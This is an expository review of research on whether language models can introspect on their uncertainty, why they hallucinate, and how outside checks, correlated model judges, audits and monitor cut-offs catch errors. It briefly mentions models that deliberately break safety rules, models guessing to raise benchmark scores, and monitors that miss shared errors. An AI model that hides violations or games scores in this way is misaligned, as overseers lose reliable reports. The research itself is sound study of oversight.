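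### What counts as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose an undemanding definition under which a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states or mechanisms and that state or mechanism helps cause the description. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no means of doing. They attribute the description to imitation of human writers and do not count it as introspection.

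Their second case concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next token. The model has no direct access to this setting, but it can read the text it has already produced and judge whether it looks random. Comșa and Shanahan count a correct answer reached this way as minimal introspection.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can accurately report a fever, and the fever helped to cause his report, but he has only read a thermometer. They require privileged access, meaning that the system must learn about its state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less.

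In one experiment, four models had to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence and then judge their own sampling temperature. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. In a second test, models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models judged it from the same prompt and sentence.

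Zakharova's related objection in *Missing the Subject* is that a person who introspects a pain cannot be wrong about whose pain it is, but a model that infers its temperature from text could draw the same conclusion about another system. Zakharova also argues that current models lack the persistent subject that introspection requires. This requirement matters more for whether a model has self-knowledge than for whether its reports are accurate.

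A model's privileged access to its own uncertainty matters more to an overseer who has few other ways to measure that uncertainty. A user who sees only text would have to ask a question many times to measure it, so an accurate report in a single answer would save a lot of work. A company that can read token probabilities may gain little from the same report.

The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether models have access to their own internal states. In one study it describes, researchers compared models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. But Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than another model with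 the same information.

### Placing a concept in a model's activations

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested self-reports by directly changing a model's internal state. To find a pattern for a concept such as dust, Lindsey recorded Claude's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey then added the dust pattern to the model's activations.

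A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has already written "dust" could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the commercial versions of Claude never reported one. Injecting concepts also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions.

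The ability was fragile. After one injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no explanation of the experiment, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. Opus 4.1 would normally call the word an accident. If Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model tended to say it had intended the word. Its report therefore depended on its earlier state, as faithful reporting requires, but the report was false because Lindsey had chosen the word. A report that closely follows an internal state will also repeat any errors in that state.

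### Detecting a disturbance without identifying it

Lindsey's criteria combined detecting an injected concept with naming it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured the two separately in large open models, using 821 concepts and tens of thousands of trials. They calculated their rates from coherent responses only.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
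|---|---|---|
| Injections detected, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Injected concept named correctly, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

When the models guessed the injected concept wrong, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, most often apples, rather than things related to it. If they could partly read the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is. On this view, the models name the right concept only because the injection makes them more likely to talk about it.

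Some of the apparent detections were not introspection either. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that a researcher had injected a thought into a different model as into Qwen itself. Lederman and Mahowald found other layers where it made the claim about a different model much less often. Even at one of these layers, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so some of its detections seem to be genuine.

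The models' answers also understated what their activations contained. When a model answered that it had detected nothing, its middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection, but later layers suppressed the signal. A monitor that read the middle layers might therefore catch disturbances missing from the model's answers.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models were specifically detecting injections into their activations or just anything unusual. The researchers added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but did not change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both passed a version of Lindsey's original test, but they also classified many of the obsession prompts as injections. When the researchers offered "manipulated prompt"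 as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

Singh and colleagues also examined experiments that models can pass without introspection. Li Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some examples, and asked it to sort new sentences. The model scored well above chance, which the researchers took as evidence of introspection. But simple classifiers given only the model's initial representations of the words did at least as well. This criticism does not apply to Lindsey's experiment, because the prompt gives no hint of which concept the researcher has injected.

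Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own states as states, as well as have privileged access to them. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some threshold, and might be very accurate without representing anything about itself. Such a rule would suffice for oversight, which needs accuracy. The confusion between injections and odd prompts is a more serious problem. A model with only a general sense that something is odd might express doubt because a question was strange, not because its answers would vary.

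Injection experiments may still reveal something about ordinary self-reports. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report signals that arise in their normal operation, and found that the models used some of the same components for this as for detecting anomalies. The paper does not establish whether models have privileged access without such training.

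### Acting on confidence

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoided self-reports by adapting a method from animal research, in which an animal can skip a trial when it is unsure. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on 50 practice questions, then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate. The goal is the highest team score. A model that could use its own confidence would keep the questions it was likely to get right. In Goldstein and Waxman's terms, the game measures which answers a model relies on, not its self-reports about them.

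The 17 models, released between early 2024 and August 2025, answered science and general-knowledge questions. A model might decline a question just because it has features that make it look hard, such as length, so Ackerman adjusted the results for such features. After that, the correlation between getting a question right in an earlier test and choosing to answer it was never above 0.3. Few models showed a significant effect on all four question sets.

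A model can do poorly on that measure even if it acts on its confidence, because its confidence may be a poor guide to correctness. Ackerman therefore also compared the models' choices with how widely they had spread their probability over the possible answers. The strongest correlation was nearly 0.5, so this spread accounted for about a quarter of the variation in choices that the other features left unexplained. Most of the models that provided probabilities showed some effect, and newer ones generally did better. Some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, so the game may underestimate what they could detect.

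A second game tested whether models could anticipate their own answers. Ackerman told a model that its previous answer to a question was wrong, without showing the answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model had to work out what it would have said and avoid it. For comparison, Ackerman also told models only that their first answer had been lost. Some models changed their answers more often when told the first was wrong. In a 2026 summary, Ackerman reports that only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini did so on both question sets in a way that simpler strategies, such as answering more randomly, could not explain. Other models did best at delegating, so judging one's confidence and predicting one's answer may be separate skills.

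The two games give better evidence about uncertainty than the injection experiments because they test confidence that arises naturally and varies by degrees. They support a modest version of Yona and colleagues' claim. Models have some usable information about their own uncertainty, but the models tested used only part of it and often relied on how hard a question looked.

### Training models to confess

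If models have this information, training might teach them to admit when they have made something up. Yona and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joglekar and colleagues as evidence that this is hard. By their account, the study showed that training can teach models to confess intentional safety violations, but that it does not carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues infer that a model cannot learn to report errors that it does not represent internally.

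This explanation fits honest mistakes. A model that is confident of a falsehood has no record of the error to report, so even a perfectly faithful model would report that it was sure. By contrast, a model that deliberately breaks a rule may have a record of doing so in its reasoning or activations.

The explanation is less convincing for hallucinations in general. Labelled probes find signs of many false answers, especially guesses, so models often represent something that correlates with error. Training on deliberate violations may not have taught the models to report these signs. The result would be evidence against the feasibility of faithful uncertainty only if the models still failed to confess answers they were unsure of after being trained to report doubt rather than misconduct.

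### What an accurate report would reveal about truth

A model's accurate report of its uncertainty is evidence about whether its answers are true, but mainly when the model reports doubt. Suppose a model accurately reports that it gives its main answer to a question 60% of the time and conflicting answers the rest of the time. At most one of these answers can be right, so if someone keeps asking, at least 40% of the replies will be wrong. We can know this without consulting an outside source. The main answer may still be right, so the report is a reason to check that answer rather than reject it.

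A model's high confidence in an answer doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. If a model is asked where Obama was born and truthfully reports that it would say "Chicago" 99% of the time, at least 1% of its replies must be wrong, but all of them might be. The report would be equally accurate whether or not Obama was born there.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 80 in answers it is unsure of and 20 in answers it is sure of. If it states every answer confidently, the user has no warning of any error. If it becomes perfectly faithful to its own confidence, it will flag the 80 and state the other 20 confidently. This would be a large improvement, but the user might then trust those 20 more than before, because the model's stated confidence would be more informative.

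The same problem affects models that can look things up. Yona and colleagues want such models to use their uncertainty to decide when to search, which would avoid needless searches and prompt a model to check its guesses. But a model that searched only when it was unsure would not look up Obama's birthplace if it was wrongly confident that the answer was Chicago.

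## How often deployed models guess, and why

Outside researchers can't read the activations of the leading commercial models, but they can count how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have said "I don't know". The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience to measure this. The firm says a language model wrote the original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering six fields, including law, health and software engineering. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy or were already public, corrects ambiguous and erroneous ones, and adds new ones.

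### Guess rates and accuracy

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100.

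Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its accuracy is 60%, its net score is 50 and its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%. The share of its answers that are wrong is lower than its hallucination rate, at 10/70, or about 14%.

A low hallucination rate is easy to achieve, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. On an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, while much larger models had the highest accuracy. The table therefore shows both hallucination rate and accuracy for four recent models, converted to numbers per 100 questions.

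| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% | 65 or more | 21 or fewer | 14 or fewer |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | about 65 | 17 to 18 | 17 to 18 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |

The figures for the last three models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Opus's accuracy follows from its net score of 48, because 65 right answers minus half of the other 35 gives 47.5. The Astra figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which ranks Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and therefore ahead of Opus. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a hallucination rate of 55%.

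Argon's low rate comes with many refusals, since it fully answered only about half of the questions. Carbon made a smaller tradeoff, getting about 7 fewer questions right than Opus but about 12 fewer wrong. About 7% of Carbon's answers were wrong, compared with 21% of Opus's.

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. "High" is the top setting for Argon, while OpenAI and Anthropic also offer "max", so the models may have done different amounts of reasoning. This could affect the comparison, because Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which longer reasoning made models hallucinate more and decline to answer less often. However, GPT-6 Astra's net score on the earlier version of the test was almost the same at "high" (44) and "xhigh" (43).

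The choice of questions can matter more. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the old questions and 4% on the new ones, while its accuracy was 50% on the old and 48% on the new. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate hardly changed, going from 51% to 50%. Some of the errors counted against Argon on the old questions may have been caused by faults in the questions or the answer key. Such faults would account for a larger share of the total for a model that makes few errors of its own.

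Companies also publish their own figures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed GPT-6 Astra's result on an internal hallucination test from 4.2% to 2%, and that the company's published scores were the best at any effort setting. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that OpenAI's technical documentation did not always properly explain how it ran its tests. Figures of 2% on one test and about 50% on another can both be accurate, because the tests may differ in their questions and counting methods.

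### Coverage and refusal on SimpleQA Verified

SimpleQA Verified (Haas and colleagues, 2025) is a set of short factual questions with clear answers, many about obscure subjects. Yona and colleagues plotted the results of leading models on it and found two groups. Most models rarely refused, so they gave many right answers but also many wrong ones. The others were right more often when they answered, but refused so many questions that they gave fewer right answers overall. No model came close to answering most questions while making few errors.

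Yona and colleagues take the empty region of the plot as evidence that models cannot separate their right answers from their wrong ones. The empty region is consistent with that explanation, and so is their simulation of how many right answers a model must withhold to avoid errors. But the plot shows each model only at the balance between answering and refusing that its developer chose. Models that could separate their right and wrong answers fairly well would still leave the region empty if their developers had trained them to answer nearly everything. The models also differ in how many questions they can answer correctly, so the plot does not show how many right answers any one of them would lose by refusing more often.

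### Facts that appear once in the training text

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains the errors in two stages. The first concerns base models, which have only been pretrained. The paper considers arbitrary facts, meaning those that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

Suppose a training text contains ten true statements about birthdays. Five give Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, and two give the birthdays of people who are each mentioned only once. Those last two make up 20% of the statements, a share called the "singleton rate". Alan Turing showed that this rate estimates the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new, since a source that has kept introducing new people will probably introduce more.

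A model guessing the birthday of someone missing from its training text has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If 20% of questions are about such people and the model always gives a date, it will get nearly 20% of all questions wrong. Most of its errors will be about these people, because it may well have memorised the birthdays that appeared in the text only once.

Ten statements are far too few for a guarantee. The theorem says that, with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than

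s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of statements and 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. With s at 20% and δ at zero, a million statements guarantee an error rate of at least 7.7%, and 100 million guarantee at least 18%. The paper also proves that a suitable algorithm can keep the rate close to s, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

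The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often responses that the model gives more than a certain probability appear in the training text and how often they appear in the model's own output. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could predict the text better just by rescaling some of its probabilities. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but if the training text always gave a date, its δ would be 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing. The researchers therefore hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

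The errors this theorem describes are also among the easiest for a model to detect without outside checks, because its guesses at an unknown birthday vary when the question is repeated. The theorem explains why a base model guesses, but it does not imply that the model has no sign that it is guessing. The paper treats falsehoods copied from the training text as a separate cause of error, some of which no internal monitor would detect.

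### Why guessing pays

Post-training, the phase that turns a base model into an assistant, could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns zero, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than declining. A random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365 of a point. The researchers reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine graded this way. Giving a model access to a search engine does not remove the incentive, because guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search fails.

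They propose a penalty for wrong answers. The person setting the test chooses a confidence threshold t, tells the model about it, and subtracts t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, while "I don't know" still earns zero. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The paper mistakenly gives it as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. With the 3-point penalty, an answer with a 90% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the model should give it. At 75% the expected score is zero. At 60% it is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should decline. Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT,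 have also used penalties to discourage guessing.

AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. Changing the penalty changes which of the models looks best:

| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 54 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 46 | 42 |

The last column may understate Opus's performance, because Opus might have declined more questions if it had been told to expect the larger penalty. This is why the researchers want the instructions to state the threshold. They also want the main tests of ability to include it, because they expect a few specialised hallucination tests to have little influence if all the others still reward guessing.

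Some rankings already give credit for declining. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index, in which AA-Omniscience accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others. If it guesses, it gets 70 right, and all 30 of its other responses are wrong, so its hallucination rate is 100%. If it declines, it gets 60 right and has a hallucination rate of 0%. Assuming the index scores avoiding hallucinations as 100 minus the hallucination rate, guessing contributes 7 points and declining contributes 11. But another 10% of the index comes from a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, and the original exam gave no credit for "I don't know".

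### Separating willingness to guess from inability to tell

Results from OpenAI's successive models suggest that much guessing depends on how a model is trained. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, 57%, but a net score of only 20, which implies a hallucination rate of about 86%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate then fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. If nearly all of the older model's errors had been indistinguishable to it from knowledge, training a model to decline more often would also have made it decline many questions it would have answered correctly.

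This evidence is indirect, because GPT-6 Astra may also have more knowledge than its predecessor, which could have offset the right answers lost by declining to answer. The differences between companies are also hard to interpret without knowing how each one trains its models. They fit the grading argument, but also any other account in which developers choose how cautious a model should be.

A low rate of wrong answers doesn't prove that a model can detect its own errors. A model that declined questions at random would also give fewer wrong answers, but its right answers would fall in the same proportion. Argon may have declined some questions that it would have gotten wrong without any internal sign of error, along with questions it would have gotten right that looked the same internally. Its 2 wrong answers per 100 questions are therefore not an upper limit on the errors that no internal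 signal could reveal.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how a model would have answered the questions it declined. They could require an answer to every question, then ask the same questions again with stated thresholds such as 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. If the model dropped mostly wrong answers as the threshold rose, it could tell many of its wrong answers from its right ones and had been guessing by habit. If it dropped the same share of its right answers as of its wrong ones, the threshold would have made it more cautious but no better at finding its errors.

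The model might still have signs of doubt that it did not use, so researchers should also score every required answer with the best internal monitors available. Suppose a model gives 650 right answers and 350 wrong ones, and a monitor that approves 95% of the right answers rejects 250 of the wrong ones. The model could have used this monitor to avoid those 250 errors, but it would also have withheld about 33 right answers. At most, the other 100 errors are undetectable from inside without rejecting more right answers, and a better monitor might catch some of them. If the training text contains neither the right answer nor anything that conflicts with the wrong one, the error is a good candidate for one that no internal monitor could catch.

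## What outside checks add and how to design them

A check counts as outside if its verdict can change with the truth while the model's internal state stays the same. For example, if a model claims that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, his birth certificate is an outside check. It lists Honolulu because officials in Hawaii recorded the birth there in 1961, and the model had no part in that. If Obama had been born in Chicago but the model's training text had been the same, the model would be in the same state and give the same answer, but the certificate would be different.

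An outside check needs information that the model's state did not already determine. Fetched search results meet this requirement, even though the model reads them. A second copy of the model would approve "Chicago" for the same reason that the first copy gave it, even if the second copy ran on a separate computer or had a different owner.

An outside check can be useful without being very accurate. In the earlier example, 1,000 answers share an internal state, and 930 of them are true and 70 false. Suppose a checker consults separate evidence and gives the right verdict on 90% of the true answers and 90% of the false ones. It approves 837 true answers and 7 false ones, so the error rate among approved answers falls from 7% to 0.8%. The checker is less accurate than the model, which was right 93% of the time, but it makes different mistakes. It also rejects 93 true answers, so someone should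 recheck the rejected answers before discarding them.

### What each kind of check can reach

| Outside check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit by people with their own evidence | Any kind of error in the sample | Rare errors, and mistakes that the auditors share |
| Search of current sources | False associations and facts that have changed | Falsehoods that the sources repeat |
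| Calculator, program or measuring instrument | Wrong sums and wrong quantities | A badly framed problem |
| Proof checker | Invalid steps in a proof | A formal statement that does not express the intended claim |
| Another language model | Errors peculiar to the first model | Errors that both models make |

A web search can supply the name of a town's new mayor, but it would not correct the date of a battle if every website had copied that date from the same mistaken chronicle. Only evidence with a separate origin, such as a dated coin from the battlefield, could correct it.

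Search also adds less when a model has memorised the sources. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, got 98% of the final answers right with internet access and 92% without it. Most agents' scores changed little, which the researchers take as a sign that the models have memorised much of the literature.

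Calculation tools mainly fix calculation errors. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, compared 209 pairs of answers that models gave with and without tools. With tools, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, but conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75. A program can correctly solve an equation without indicating that it was the wrong one to use.

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and the steps before it. It is an unusual outside check because it reads only the proof, which the model may have written itself. This works because a valid proof from true axioms cannot have a false conclusion. The same proof could not exist if the theorem were false, so the same-state argument does not apply. But someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what it should. If a theorem about all numbers with some property is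 mistakenly written with a property that no number has, the program will accept a proof of it, whatever the theorem claims about those numbers.

### Why independence matters

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of a model's errors. If their misses are independent, only 1% of the errors get past both, because the second checker catches 90% of what the first missed. If they miss the same errors, the second checker adds nothing, and 10% still get past both.

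Most real pairs lie somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share of errors that both checkers miss:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. For two checkers that each miss 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. With a correlation of 0.28, which is the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for one kind of probe, both checkers would miss about 3.5% of the errors. That is more than three times as many as independent checkers would miss.

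Researchers measured how often models make the same mistakes by having 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge the same claims. When the researchers asked the models directly, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time on average. When they used probes to read the models' activations instead, the figure was 9.1%, after adjusting the comparison so that both methods called equally many claims true. The probes did better because each was more accurate, not because their mistakes were more independent. Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate one's errors.

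Pairing models from different families (lines of related models, usually from one developer) had limited benefit. For one kind of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another kind, that share was slightly higher across families than within them.

Some shared errors can be detected without labels. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they share an error, and you can tell without knowing any arithmetic. On three sets of claims, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models agreed on was false, and contradictions of this kind proved that at least 2% to 11% of it was. The difference comes largely from cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so their answers don't contradict each other.

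### How often language models err alike

When two language models are both wrong on a multiple-choice question, they often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that this happened 60% of the time among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with the 33% expected if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, which may explain part of the overlap, but a second model used as a check would still miss the errors it shares with the first.

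More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. They then had nine models judge other models' written answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% to 41%) on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

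Adding more judges does not solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the one most of 100 people had chosen. To estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth, Kohli divided the number of judges, k, by 1 + (k − 1)φ, where φ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 2.6.

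When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority, but the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people from the human answers, and these were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges.

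Correlations between pairs of models also do not determine how often a whole group fails together. If each of three checkers misses 50 out of 100 errors, and each pair misses 25 in common, the three might all miss the same 25, or there might be no error that all three miss. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) therefore measured the joint failure rate directly. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 17, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could have produced a right answer to those problems. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

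Faults in the tests inflate some of these figures. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all missed the same 160 questions in an exam of more than 12,000. In some cases where nearly all the models chose the same "wrong" answer, the exam was at fault.

The overlap in errors also depends on the task. Tan, Sun and colleagues found that a second model seldom repeated the first one's consistent errors, but they used open questions, which have many possible wrong answers. Another model is therefore a real outside check, though weaker than its accuracy suggests. Asking the same model again is a still weaker check. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to each of a set of hard science questions. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

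Someone choosing a second checker should use a sample of labelled answers to count how many of the first model's errors each candidate catches. This count is a better guide than a candidate's overall accuracy or which company made it.

### How many answers to check

People with their own evidence can find errors that every model shares, but they can check only a small fraction of what a model produces. If a share r of the answers are false, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − r)ⁿ. This is 4.9% when r is 1% and n is 300, so auditors who find no errors in 300 random answers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after an audit that finds no errors is 3 divided by the number of checks, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. A single error among 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about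 1.6%.

The same formula gives the chance of encountering a kind of error that nobody has thought to look for. If such an error occurs in 0.5% of answers, it has a 78% chance of appearing at least once in 300 checks and a 95% chance in 600. The auditors also have to recognise it. If they overlook one in ten such errors, the chance of finding at least one in 600 checks drops to 93%. If they share the model's mistake and overlook all of them, they won't find any, however many answers they check.

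Checking a model's calibration takes a larger sample when the model makes fewer errors. *The Verification Tax* argues that miscalibration becomes undetectable when the sample is expected to contain fewer than about one error. At an error rate of 0.1%, 300 answers contain 0.3 errors on average, and about three quarters of such samples contain none.

An audit applies only to the kind of answers that the auditors sampled, and only for a limited time. For example, a clean result in March gives no assurance about the system's answers on mayors who took office in May. *The Verification Tax* suggests calculating an expiry date from how fast calibration error drifts. If it drifts by half a percentage point a month and a user can tolerate a change of 2 points, the result is good for four months.

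### Which answers to check

Auditors can't tell how many errors an internal monitor misses if they check only the answers it flags as doubtful, even when most errors are among those answers. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers. The monitor flags 1,000, of which 300 are false, and passes 9,000, of which 90 are false. Auditors who checked every flagged answer would find the same 300 errors whether 90 or 900 of the passed answers were false. If they also checked 300 of the passed answers at random, they would find about 3 errors in the first case and about 30 in the second.

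A similar gap can affect audits of answer keys. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine six physics tests. On four of them, the physicists looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. On three of these four tests, 148 of the 152 apparent failures came from faults in the question, the answer key or the grading software. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. But checking only apparent failures could not uncover wrong answers that matched a wrong key, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high.

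*The Verification Tax* recommends active querying, in which auditors choose what to check according to what they have found so far. The aim is to measure calibration error, and the method has two phases:

1. The auditors spread half of their checks evenly over a range of confidence levels, to find out where the model is overconfident and where it is underconfident.
2. They spend the other half on the levels where the direction is clear, to measure the size of the gap.

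Knowing whether a model is overconfident or underconfident helps because calibration error counts every gap between confidence and accuracy as positive. Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time overall. In two batches of 20 answers, it might get 17 right and then 19. An auditor who averaged the sizes of the gaps would report a calibration error of 0.05 when there is none. An auditor who knows the direction can average the signed differences instead, so that chance variations cancel out.

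According to the paper, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to (Lε/m)^(1/3) with random checks and √(ε/m) with active querying, where m is the number of checks, ε is the model's error rate and L limits how quickly the gap can change with confidence. Halving the estimation error would take eight times as many random checks but four times as many active ones. With 10,000 checks, an error rate of 16% and L at 2.5, the two formulas differ by a factor of about 8.5, although the paper's figure is about 5.

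The proof for active querying is flawed because it assumes that the direction stays unclear only over a narrow range of confidence levels. If the gap is small everywhere, the direction may be unclear at every level. The method still worked in the paper's own test on the MMLU exam. With 2,000 checks, its estimates for three models were off by less than 0.01, and they improved faster than estimates from random checks. But those models had calibration errors between 0.12 and 0.26, so the direction was probably easy to find, and a better-calibrated model would be a harder test.

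### Cut-offs and conformal methods

If a monitor approves only answers that score above a cut-off, a stricter cut-off works like a wider margin for error. It makes approval safer but withholds more of what the model knows. The table shows how this might look for a model that gives 800 true answers and 200 false ones.

| Cut-off | True answers approved | False answers approved | True answers withheld |
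|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 760 | 120 | 40 |
| 0.80 | 600 | 50 | 200 |
| 0.95 | 350 | 20 | 450 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.95 removes 30 errors but withholds another 250 true answers. The 20 remaining errors are the ones the monitor scores highest, so removing them this way would withhold the most true answers per error. An outside check can recover some of the withheld answers and catch errors with high scores.

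Conformal methods use labelled answers to choose a cut-off with a guarantee. Suppose people have identified 199 false answers from a model, and the monitor has scored each one. The designer ranks the scores from lowest to highest and sets the cut-off at the 190th, and the monitor approves only answers that score higher. If the next false answer comes from the same source as the other 199, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, ignoring ties. The monitor approves the answer only if its score falls in the top ten places, so the chance of approval is 10/200, or 5%.

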